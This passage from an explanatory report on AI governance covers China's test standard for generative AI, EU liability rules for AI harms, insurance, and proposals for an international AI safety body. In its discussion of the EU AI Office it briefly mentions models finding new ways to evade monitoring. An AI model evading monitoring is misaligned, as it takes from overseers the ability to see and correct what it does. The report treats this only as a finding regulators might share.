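China relies on several narrower rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, specifies how to test these services. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them.

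The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a company that wants to register has good reason to meet it. This quickly turns technical guidance into something close to binding law. It also shows that a government can enforce numerical tests of AI models when it chooses the questions and controls access to the market.

China's tests mostly concern what a model says, including whether it produces political content that the government forbids. Regulators would learn little from a 90% pass rate on such questions about whether the model could hack into a hospital's computers. The measures also exempt services that companies don't offer to the public, so they would miss a powerful model used only internally. China's example supports measurable duties, but not these particular tests.

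### Liability

Regulators try to prevent harm, while liability law makes someone pay for it afterwards, though the prospect of paying can also change what a company does beforehand. In the hospital example, an attack would cause €300 million of damage. Even with a cautious margin, safeguards cut the yearly risk from 14% to 4.4%, and so cut the expected yearly damage from about €42 million to €13 million. A provider that had to pay for all the damage would therefore have reason to spend up to €29 million a year on those safeguards. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses, that would fall to €2.9 million.

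In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that an AI system caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected liability. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act.

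The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

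This last rule could give the AI Act extra force. Suppose criminals use a model to lock a hospital's records, and a patient is injured as a result. If the provider had skipped required safety work, the patient could argue that the model was defective. The provider would reply that Article 55 isn't the kind of product safety requirement the rule covers, and that the criminals caused the injury. No court has settled either point.

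The Directive leaves out many systemic harms. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or damage to an election. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses. It also would not help the users in the earlier chatbot example, since none of them could prove what caused their depression.

Another reason liability works best as a supplement to regulation is that a disaster could cost far more than a small developer owns. The developer would go bankrupt whether the damage was €1 billion or €100 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger loss. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before setting a price. But insurers have little past data on such losses, so their first prices would be close to guesses.

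### Proposals for an international body

A model's provider, its users and the people it harms may all be in different countries. In 2026 Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed it. Uuk reports that the EU supports the plan, while the United States opposes international regulation because it could slow innovation. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax".

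Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The open letter to EU leaders that called for better checks on providers' claims also asked them to support this board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which only advises and coordinates. A board with the same role could collect incident reports in one format, compare countries' rules and warn governments about shared weaknesses. It would be fairly easy to set up because no country would have to give up power.

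A body that could inspect AI developers would need much more than these frameworks provide. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites because governments agreed to inspections in treaties, and because nuclear material is hard to hide. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but a trained model fits on a few storage devices. Inspectors could therefore check the training of new models more easily than the use of existing ones.

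Without the United States, either kind of body would lack direct access to most leading developers. It could still learn a good deal from the EU, since the AI Office receives unredacted reports from companies that sell there. The Code's chairs urged the Office to use what it learns in international discussions, while respecting trade secrets. Sharing general findings, such as a new way that models evade monitoring, would be easier than sharing the reports.

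Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU hopes the result of the American elections will help, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has cautioned that discussions with Congress will take time. The US president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. A binding treaty that includes the United States is therefore unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind.
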